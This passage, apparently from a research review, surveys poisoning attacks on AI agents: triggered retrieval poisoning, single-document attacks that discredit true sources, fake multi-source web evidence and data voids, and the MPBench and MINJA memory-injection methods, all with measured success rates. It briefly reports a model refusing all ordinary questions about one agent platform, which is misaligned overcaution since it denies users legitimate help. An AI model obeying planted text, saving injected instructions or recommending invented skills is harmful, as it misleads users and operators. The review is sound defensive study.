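$$-\frac{1}{m|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert e(q\oplus t)-c_n\rVert \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert e(q\oplus t)-\bar e_t\rVert.$$

The expression falls as the triggered requests move away from the clean clusters and closer together, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these aims. The search starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and replaces one token at a time. It favours replacements that read naturally in the request and make the model more likely to choose the harmful action.

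Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested three agents:

- A driving agent had 23,000 stored experiences, to which they added 20 poisoned ones. The aim was to make the car stop suddenly.
- A question-answering agent drew on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, to which they added 4 poisoned entries.
- An agent that manages health records had 700 stored experiences, to which they added 2. Deleting patient information is one of the harmful actions the researchers describe.

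The abstract published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, reports an average attack success rate of at least 80 per cent on each agent, with at most 1 per cent loss of normal performance and a poison rate below 0.1 per cent. The detailed results do not fully match these figures. Two entries in about 700 is a poison rate of roughly 0.3 per cent. The 80 per cent claim matches the retrieval rate, which counts tests where every example the agent retrieved was poisoned and averaged 81.2 per cent. The end-to-end rate, which counts harmful outcomes such as a collision, averaged 62.6 per cent. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by 0.74 percentage points on average.

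Even 62.6 per cent may overstate the poison's effect. In one test of the question-answering agent, a rival attack filled the retrieved examples with poison only 1.2 per cent of the time and never produced the target action, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1 per cent. The agent answered only about half its questions correctly without an attack, so the measure probably counts some ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

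The attack assumes that the attacker can add entries to the store and has full access to an embedding model for tuning the trigger. This model does not always have to be the one the target system uses, because triggers tuned on one embedding model often worked on others, including an OpenAI model that the researchers could access only through its public interface. The trigger must also appear in the request, so an attacker who does not send the requests must get someone else to include it. Small changes to the trigger can make it less effective. Inserting three random letters cut the retrieval rate on one version of the driving agent from 80.0 to 46.9 per cent.

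### Attacks with a single document

Five near-identical passages about one question might attract attention, and some attackers will get only one chance to add text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted text per question. That text usually appears in the prompt alongside passages that give the right answer, so the attacker writes it to discredit them by presenting the right answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information.

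*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that uses a chain of fabricated evidence and appeals to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a planted document written as a short history. The document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. A language model then checks whether the document alone produces the wrong answer and, if it doesn't, revises it up to twice.

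Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, planting one document per question. The ranges show the share of questions on which each model adopted the attacker's answer.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one document | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
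| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG's passages often ranked higher than ToxicRAG's. On NQ, a planted document ranked first for 90 per cent of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47 per cent under ToxicRAG. Once a document is in the prompt, its explanation of why the other sources are wrong seems to matter more than its rank.

These percentages are a poor guide to results on a real corpus, however. For NQ, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 poisoned ones, so poisoned passages made up nearly half the corpus. They made up a third for HotpotQA. ToxicRAG did worst on MS-MARCO, where the index held 9,139 clean passages, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

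The researchers also acknowledge that their retrieval figures count any poisoned document, including one written for a different question. They note that each result comes from a single run of 100 questions, with no margin of error reported, and that different attacks may have been tested on different questions. The comparison between attacks is therefore only suggestive, especially on MS-MARCO, where ToxicRAG led the best competing attack by at most 4 points.

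### Graph-based retrieval

Some systems organise their documents as a graph before anyone asks a question. A language model reads each document, extracts the people, products and other items it mentions, and records the relations between them. To answer a question, the software finds the relevant items and follows their links, so it can combine facts from several documents.

Copying a question into the start of a passage may achieve nothing, because the extraction step keeps the stated relations and can discard the wording. The false claim has to be extracted as a relation and attached to an item that customers' questions lead to. But one false relation could affect many answers. If the shop's graph links every product to a single returns policy, and the attacker adds "90 days" to that policy, the error could affect answers about shoes, gifts and late deliveries without a separate passage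 for each.

### The same poison in four designs

How a system reads what it retrieves can matter as much as how the attacker writes the document. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted one document per question among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and compared four designs, all running on GPT-5-mini:

- **Standard RAG** fetches ten passages and answers in one step.
- **Agentic RAG** lets the model decide what to search for, and search again if it wants to.
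- **Debate** gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer.
- **Recursive processing** collects every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600. The model writes code to search and compare them, and calls itself on selected parts.

Korn kept 921 NQ questions for which the correct evidence normally appeared in the top ten. He tested two kinds of poison, a plainly written false passage and a CorruptRAG passage that attacks the credibility of other sources. An attack counted as successful only if the response gave the wrong answer and did not give the right one. The two attack columns include only questions that the design answered correctly without poison and for which the poison reached the model.

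| Design | Correct with no attack | Fooled by plain false passage | Fooled by CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Three of the designs are about equally accurate without an attack, yet CorruptRAG fooled the standard design more than three times as often as the recursive one. An agent that can search again seems able to overcome a simple false claim by finding other sources, but it copes less well with a document written to discredit those sources. When CorruptRAG fooled the agentic design, 63 per cent of the wrong answers repeated the attack's language about outdated or incorrect information, compared with 34 per cent for the standard design.

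Korn also worked out how much of CorruptRAG's advantage came from being retrieved more often. The retriever fetched CorruptRAG's documents almost every time, but fetched the plain false passages for only about 61.5 per cent of questions in the three designs that search for ten passages at a time. Across all 921 questions, CorruptRAG's success rate against standard RAG was 50.2 percentage points higher than the plain passage's. He attributes 18.0 of those points to better retrieval and 32.2 to more persuasive text. For the agentic design, he attributes 4.3 points to retrieval and 30.2 to the text.

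The recursive design's result is harder to interpret because Korn's experiment can't separate two possible explanations. The design may reason better about conflicting evidence, or the poison may have less influence as one passage in 2,600 than as one in ten. The design is slow, with a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agentic design and 6.4 for the standard one.

The debate figures probably reflect Korn's implementation more than the idea of debate. His version failed to commit to an answer on 41.4 per cent of questions even without an attack, and he used a different model from the original researchers. The comparison also rests on one model, one dataset and an attacker who did not adapt the poison to each design. An attacker who knew the target was an agent could write documents to exploit its tendency to search again, so these rates may be too low.

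### How practical are these attacks?

An attacker can't know exactly what a customer will type, so Zou and colleagues tested whether the attack still works when questions are reworded. They had GPT-4 rephrase each target question five ways and left the planted passages unchanged. The black-box attack still succeeded on 87 per cent of the rephrased questions from NQ, 93 per cent from HotpotQA and 79 per cent from MS-MARCO. The attacker therefore has to guess the subject of a question more than its wording, which is easy for a question about a shop's refund period and much harder for one that depends on the details of one customer's order.

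Korn found that questions with short factual answers tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while questions with longer, multi-part answers more often resisted the attack. Most published success rates come from questions with short answers, such as "90 days", and may not carry over to tasks such as summarizing a contract.

The objection about small corpora applies to *ToxicRAG* and to the health-record test in *AgentPoison*, but not to *PoisonedRAG*. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 passages, and the black-box version succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of the target questions. Size offers little protection because, to be retrieved, a planted passage has to score higher than the $k$-th best clean passage for its question, and adding millions of passages about other subjects does not raise that threshold. A larger corpus helps only if it contains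 more good passages on the same point.

Write access is the least tested assumption, because the researchers in all these experiments put the poisoned documents straight into the index. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a website or work inside the company. For Wikipedia they rely on the estimate by Carlini and colleagues, which doesn't give the chance that a particular edit would survive in a particular company's corpus. Lu and colleagues place the question outside the scope of their study. The end-to-end risk could therefore be nearly as high as the published success rates for a shop that indexes customer reviews unchecked, but very low for a corpus that only a few trusted staff can edit. Attackers who can't write to the corpus may still reach an agent through the open web or its memory, which later sections cover.

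More elaborate systems lower the attack's success rate but don't prevent it. Zou and colleagues tested the attack on two RAG systems that judge the relevance or quality of what they retrieve, and it still worked 70 to 87 per cent of the time. Such checks don't help much against a passage written to be relevant. Against an agent that could search repeatedly, the black-box attack succeeded on 72 per cent of questions from NQ, 58 per cent from HotpotQA and 52 per cent from MS-MARCO. This fits Korn's finding that agents resist poisoning better than one-step systems.

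The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), in which Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran 13 attacks against seven defences. According to Korn, they found that poisoned texts written for one RAG system also worked on more advanced ones. Most of the defences reduced CorruptRAG's success rate on NQ by less than the difference between Korn's best and worst designs. Rephrasing the question, for example, lowered it only from 88 to 83 per cent. The benchmark tested only variations on the standard design, so its results don't show how well the attacks would work against agents. A later section covers filters and defences with guarantees.

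The benchmark gives some support to the objection that researchers have mostly attacked weak models, since systems built on Claude resisted markedly better than the others. *PoisonedRAG* used models from 2023 or earlier, and *ToxicRAG* used very small ones. Korn's 81.9 per cent against GPT-5-mini shows that the problem persisted in later models, but GPT-5-mini is also small, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

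A better model may also help less with a company's own documents than with these datasets. As Korn points out, GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the NQ answers in training, and may have resisted some attacks by recalling the correct answers. No model has learned the shop's refund period that way. If one page gives 30 days and a newer-looking page gives 90, even a better model may be unable to tell from the text alone which is genuine.

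## False material in outside sources

An agent that searches the live web reads pages that its operator did not choose and cannot delete. The same is true of material from public wikis, code documentation, data feeds and connected business services. An attacker can reach such an agent by publishing a page, without access to its corpus. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeSearch* that developers can audit and repair a corpus they manage, but a search agent has to deal on the spot with whatever a third-party search engine returns.

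### From a published page to an answer

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent how long the manufacturer's warranty on a pair of headphones lasts. The shop's own documents don't cover this, so the agent searches the web. A false page affects the answer only if four things happen:

1. A search engine visits the page and indexes it.
2. The search engine ranks it among the few results that the agent receives, often five or ten.
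3. The agent reads it. Some search tools return only titles and short extracts, and the model chooses which pages to open.
4. The model accepts the page's claim over whatever else it has read or learned in training.

In the earlier formula, step 1 corresponds to $A$, steps 2 and 3 to $R$, and step 4 to $U$. The attacker doesn't control the search engine, but can use techniques that website owners have developed over decades to raise their rankings. Some firms now sell the equivalent for AI assistants, called generative engine optimisation. Editing a wiki page avoids the ranking problem, because the page is already indexed and may already rank well. Volunteers may revert the edit, but an agent that reads the page before it is reverted will still see it.

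Agents also retrieve unreliable pages when nobody is attacking them. Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for ordinary user queries and found that 4.3 per cent came from content farms or similarly low-quality sites. In another test, they asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting risky or unproven treatments. They also describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had drawn from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key.

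### Why data voids are the easiest targets

A data void is a topic on which there are few or no reliable pages. A false page on such a topic has few pages to outrank, and the model is less likely to read others that contradict it. The model also probably learned little about the topic in training. A page with a false warranty period for a famous brand of headphones would compete with the manufacturer's site and hundreds of reviews, but for an obscure brand the attacker's page might be the only one that mentions a warranty.

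Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, demonstrated this on live products in February 2026. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he published a page on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as a talented hot dog eater. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did too. Gizmodo notes that the subject was easy to dominate because Google's data showed a flat line for searches on it.

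Further details come from a weaker source, an answer by the chatbot Grok that an anonymous reader posted in the comments on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). According to that answer, Germain claimed to have won a nonexistent championship in South Dakota, and the assistants were repeating his claims within about 24 hours. It also described the page as a deliberate fake. Journalists had written about the stunt by then, so the topic was presumably no longer a void.

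An attacker can also create a void by inventing something. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 in which investigators made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fabricated expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked to recommend a health bracelet.

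These demonstrations cover few questions and give no failure rate, but they show that false pages can get through the indexing and ranking steps on real search engines. Most laboratory tests skip those steps by inserting the false page directly into the results.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim about poisoning through the web concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

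NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, has run two audits of how ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok, Claude and Meta AI, handle false Russian claims. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) tested stories from a network of fake local news sites, different from Pravda, and found that the chatbots repeated them in a third of their answers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) tested claims spread by Pravda, including that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, and that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump.

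The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated the false claim, 48.2 per cent debunked it and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive. According to Nukta, a news site, seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods for developers to collect as training data or for chatbots to find through search.

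Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5 per cent, and its answers to the same question were also the least consistent.

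Three of the 13 questions were about general claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's report. The other five used details found only in Pravda's own stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Across all the answers, 34 cited a Pravda site. Each question produced 32 answers, so the citation rates by group were:

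| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 general | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 copied from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues see this as evidence for data voids. The chatbots cited Pravda where hardly anyone else had written about the claim. If Pravda had corrupted them broadly, they should have cited it on general questions too. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support the claim, but about a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves.

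The choice of questions therefore strongly affects the result. An audit of obscure claims will find more Pravda material than one that includes famous claims. But the mix of topics can't explain the whole gap between 33 and 5 per cent, because even if all 21 bad answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would have been only 13 per cent.

The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the remaining gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and requested sources, and they say NewsGuard used prompts designed to evade safety filters. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots. The researchers criticise it for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, which makes the gap hard to investigate. They also accuse it of treating answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated the claim, although The Decoder's breakdown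 lists debunking answers separately.

Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims, since that depends on how often they ask about the topics involved. The smaller study is more transparent, but it is presented as preliminary and covers one day and a narrow set of claims.

The two explanations are also compatible, as Ridl, a site on Russian politics, argues. A propagandist could fill data voids on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing so. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin content whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their data can show where the material surfaces, but not what its publishers intended.

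Voids can also close. In November 2025, a writer for UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, informally retested two of the claims NewsGuard had tested, about the effigy and Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers.

### One false page among true ones

Controlled tests, unlike the Pravda audits, can measure how a false page affects an agent that is known to have received it. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models on 300 harmless questions. For each question, they added one unreliable page, written by a language model, after five real search results. Depending on the case, the page contained misinformation, biased claims, advertising, harmful content or hidden instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the final answer had the bad effect planned for that case.

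GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5 per cent of trials when the software simply gave it the search results. The rate fell to 77.8 per cent when the model could search up to three times, and to 57.4 per cent in a "deep research" design that splits up the question and searches in several rounds. The lowest rate the researchers highlight was 4.6 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to three searches. Misinformation worked best overall. These rates are a poor measure of failure in everyday use, because the researchers kept only test cases in which the false page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B.

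In these tests, a model could sometimes answer from what it had learned in training. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) prevented this by generating four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They asked six OpenAI models 587 questions about these worlds, ten times each, with and without a false article at the top of the first search results. Several articles supported the correct answer, and the models could search as often as they needed.

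| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smallest models failed nearly every question in both conditions. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls without the false article and 6.61 with it, so the contradiction hardly led it to search more. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it, although the sample was small and came from one world.

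Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models trust the top result too much, but didn't test other positions. Dong and colleagues placed their false page last and still misled most of the models. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), compared top, middle and bottom positions for Gemini 3 Flash and found no significant difference. Whether a false page appears in the results may matter more than whether it comes first.

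### What makes a false page convincing

Chen, Ren and colleagues also compared different kinds of false material. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the top search results with material promoting a chosen product or service. The table shows how often the final answer recommended that product or service, averaged over the models.

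| False material | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 0.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the page's code | 2.4% |
| Claim only in the search extract | 1.2% |
| One page that looks institutional | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly independent sources that agree | 24.8% |
| An official-looking source, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

The models almost never followed hidden instructions. The attacks that worked contained no instructions and only imitated the signs of a trustworthy source, so a filter that looks for instructions would probably miss them.

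The number of distinct sources mattered most. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's choice in 39 per cent of cases with one source, 55 per cent with two that seemed independent, and 77 per cent with three. Repeating the same source two or three times made almost no difference. An attacker therefore gains more by making up several publishers than by copying one page many times. The Apollo-9 hoax used such a mixture, with reviews, rankings and testimonials.

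### Do newer models and cross-checking help?

Newer and larger models are often better at resisting false material, but not always. In tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8 per cent of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 per cent and the later Gemini 3.5 Flash in 25.8 per cent. Cheaper versions within a family tended to do worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed in 20.1 per cent of cases, compared with 9.1 per cent for V4 Pro.

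Bi and colleagues found much higher rates when they tested ten recent models on 120 shopping questions. They mixed pages about invented brands into 72,039 real web pages and let each agent search and open pages for up to ten rounds. The simplest false pages only asserted that a product was good, while the most elaborate added ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. The table shows how often an agent endorsed an invented brand it had seen, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned about poisoned content.

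| Model | Bare claim | Bare claim, warned | Apparent evidence | Apparent evidence, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 17.2% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 35.5% | 69.4% | 60.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8's 51.6 per cent doesn't mean that Claude models got worse after Sonnet 4.6. Bi and colleagues counted even weak endorsements such as "worth considering", and an unknown consumer brand may arouse less suspicion than an unknown clinic or law firm. The results do show that a model's near-perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

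Agents fail less often when they run more searches. Dong and colleagues allowed GPT-4.1-mini three, six or nine searches, but its failure rate stayed near 74 per cent because it usually stopped early. When they forced it to use the full allowance, the rate fell to 50, 44 and 37 per cent. Bi and colleagues likewise found that two models endorsed fewer invented brands when they could search step by step than when they received the top pages all at once, and Korn found a similar pattern in agents that search a fixed corpus. Turning on the models' reasoning mode also lowered the rate, from 50.3 to 34.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B.

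However, agents seldom check a claim properly on their own. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker hadn't written. Agents did this in about 2 per cent of cases with the ordinary prompt and 17 per cent with the warning. The warned agents checked equally often at every level of the attack, but they changed their minds less when the false pages offered apparent evidence, endorsing the brand 38.6 per cent of the time on average, against 28.6 per cent for bare claims.

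Cross-checking is also weakest in data voids, where agents need it most, because a second search may return only the attacker's other pages. Agreement between such pages made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to accept the claim. Counting sources does not help unless the agent can tell whether they are independent.

### Add-ons, data feeds and connected services

A false recommendation does more damage when it concerns the agent's own software. Chen, Ren and colleagues planted three sources that recommended an invented "skill" (an add-on that gives an agent new abilities) for tasks such as payroll and travel booking. Across three agent platforms, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16. In another ten cases, all on the OpenClaw platform, GPT-5.4-mini gave the exact command to install the skill every time. An attacker could publish malicious code under the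 skill's name and wait for users to run the command.

GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly every attack in the main test, where it searched little and seemed to rely on its training. That approach may have failed here because new add-ons appear after training ends. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the invented skills, but even with no false pages present, it gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as illegitimate.

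Data feeds and connected business services carry a different risk. If the shop's agent gets return periods from a supplier's product feed, it receives a single value, so an attacker doesn't need to rank highly in search results, and the agent sees no other pages that might contradict the false value. The attacker would generally have to break into the supplier's system or hold an account that can edit its records, which is usually harder than publishing a web page. An outsider might also take over a feed or documentation site by buying its expired domain, as Carlini and colleagues did with domains listed in image datasets. None of the four studies of search agents tested this kind of attack, so their success rates don't apply to it. If the feed listed 90 days, the agent would have little reason to doubt it, and staff who searched the shop's own documents would find only the correct period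 of 30 days.

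## How false entries get into an agent's memory

An agent retains a false claim from a web page after the session ends only if it saves the claim to long-term memory. An attacker therefore has to influence what the agent saves, and agents save information in several ways.

### Four ways of writing to memory

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines the entry's content.

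| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself | The model can't reliably tell a user's instruction from one in a document |
| Standing policy | Any content that seems worth keeping | The model's reading of the policy | The policy is vague |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's summary | The prompt doesn't separate trusted from untrusted sources |
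| Task to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's view of what the procedure should contain | Nothing checks the procedure before the agent saves it |

A customer might tell a shop's agent to remember that she prefers email, and the agent stores that preference. A letter attached to a complaint can also contain a request to remember something. As with any indirect prompt injection, the model may obey the letter as if the customer had written it.

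A standing policy is a rule in the system prompt, the developer's permanent instructions to the model. It typically tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important, so the attacker doesn't need to give an instruction. If the letter mentions in passing that the refund period is now 90 days, an agent that handles refunds will probably treat this as relevant and save it. The model also tends to lose track of which source a statement came from when its context contains several sources.

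Compaction replaces a long interaction history with a summary when the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) fills up or the session ends. Some agents save the summary to memory. Summarization prompts usually lack an instruction to distinguish what the user said from what the model read in an attachment. An attacker can also influence the timing with a long document, which uses up space in the window and can trigger compaction while the attacker's false claim is still in the window.

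Summaries can also distort a claim without an attack. Lin and colleagues note that a summariser can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. In one study they describe, agents sometimes stated a claim more confidently in their stored notes than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a saved procedure, often called a skill, and load it when a similar task comes up. They do this without being asked, for example after working out a new method or recovering from an error. If a document led the agent to take a harmful step during the task, the saved procedure includes that step. This can do more damage than a false fact, because the agent acts on a procedure directly. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use, which a later section covers.

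Whichever channel an agent uses, there is typically no check between its decision to save something and the write itself.

### Six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues describe six classes of attack on these channels. They assume an attacker who controls only some of the content the agent reads while doing a task. The attacker can't see or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user.

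- Explicit command insertion hides an instruction to remember something in that content.
- Conditional command insertion makes the instruction take effect only after the user gives a common reply, such as "yes".
- Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, so that the model treats it as important when it writes the summary.
- Policy-conformant fact injection states a false fact in plain prose that fits the agent's policy on what to save.
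- False precedent insertion presents an invented record of a task that supposedly went well, including a step that the attacker wants the agent to repeat.
- Skill-procedure insertion leads the agent through a task that it then saves as a procedure, with the attacker's step included.

A filter can look for signs of commands and heavy repetition. Invented facts, precedents and procedures look like ordinary content, and the prompt-injection detectors that the researchers tested missed more of these than of the other two kinds.

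### What MPBench measured

To test these attacks, the researchers built MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases, with 240 for skill-procedure insertion and 600 for each of the other classes. In each case, the agent did a task, such as reading a file or an email, that exposed it to poisoned material. The researchers then searched the agent's memory for an entry containing the attacker's instruction. If they found one, they started a new session, asked a question on a related subject and checked whether the entry influenced the response. A language model judged both steps, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

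They ran the cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The "use" columns count only cases in which the write succeeded, so multiplying the two rates gives the end-to-end rate. For conditional command insertion, this is

$$0.6789 \times 0.1379 = 9.4\%$$

on OpenClaw, and

$$0.7600 \times 0.9276 = 70.5\%$$

on HERMES. The table gives the same calculation for the other classes.

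| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | Use | End to end | HERMES: write | Use | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plain false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
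| Skill procedure | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

On OpenClaw, conditional commands got into memory nearly four times as often as unconditional ones but changed later behaviour only slightly more often, so write rates alone would exaggerate how much more dangerous they are. OpenClaw's averages cover only five of the six classes because it doesn't turn tasks into procedures, but leaving the sixth class out of HERMES's averages would barely change them.

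Both agents used the same model, so the gap between them must come from the surrounding software. Dash and colleagues attribute it to HERMES's more permissive policy on what to save and its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily reach. This fits the results for plain false facts, which got into HERMES's memory almost eight times as often as into OpenClaw's.

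HERMES also copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is already in context when the user asks a question. OpenClaw retrieves from its memory only when the model calls a search tool. A low use rate on OpenClaw may therefore reflect how rarely the agent searches its memory rather than how it treats a poisoned entry once it finds one.

Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers compared two complete agents rather than changing one feature at a time, so the results don't show how much safer a stricter saving policy alone would make HERMES. A stricter policy would also have a drawback, since agents save and load freely to do better on long tasks.

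The researchers acknowledge that other models might behave differently. They also didn't reproduce how an agent fetches emails, Slack messages and web pages. To test those sources, they put the poison next to the user's request in a block labelled as external data and told the agent not to trust it. The warning may have lowered the success rates, but delivering the poison directly meant the attack couldn't fail at the fetching step. The follow-up questions were always related to the poisoned entry, so the use rates don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

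### Poisoning through ordinary questions

MPBench leaves out agents whose users share one memory. An attacker can poison such an agent just by using it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this with an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*.

Like the agents in *AgentPoison*, the ones they attacked follow the examples of similar past records. Each record holds a question and the reasoning steps that answered it. The attacker picks a victim term $v$, such as one patient's ID, and a target term $t$, such as another patient's. The aim is that when a doctor asks about $v$, the agent looks up $t$ instead. The memory record that would achieve this is

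$$(a_v,\ [b_{v,t},\ R_{a_t}]).$$

Here $a_v$ is an ordinary question about the victim, and $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning that answers the same question about the target. Between them stands a bridging step, $b_{v,t}$, which gives a false reason for switching from one to the other. The attacker can't write this record directly, so they get the agent to produce it:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the victim and adds a false explanation of why the agent should use the target's data.
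2. The agent accepts the explanation, reasons its way to the target's data and saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the explanation removed. The agent retrieves the earlier exchange as an example and reasons in the same way.
4. After several rounds, the explanation has gone. The memory now holds an innocent-looking question paired with wrong reasoning, and the question closely resembles what other users will ask.

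In the shop, an attacker could use this to make the agent answer questions about one product with the return terms for another.

Dong, Xu and colleagues tested MINJA on a health-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of victim and target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with questions from other users. The agents produced and saved the intended reasoning for 98.2 per cent of the attack questions. When the researchers then asked new questions about the victim, the agents followed the attacker's reasoning 76.8 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 57.0 per cent for patient IDs to 98.9 per cent for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. The average includes cases in which some injections had failed, so it is an end-to-end rate.

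However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The health-records agent started with only four records in its memory and the other two agents with none. All but the shopping agent saved every exchange, even when the answer was wrong. When the researchers raised the number of other users' questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate for patient IDs fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent, but its success rate against the shopping agent hardly changed.

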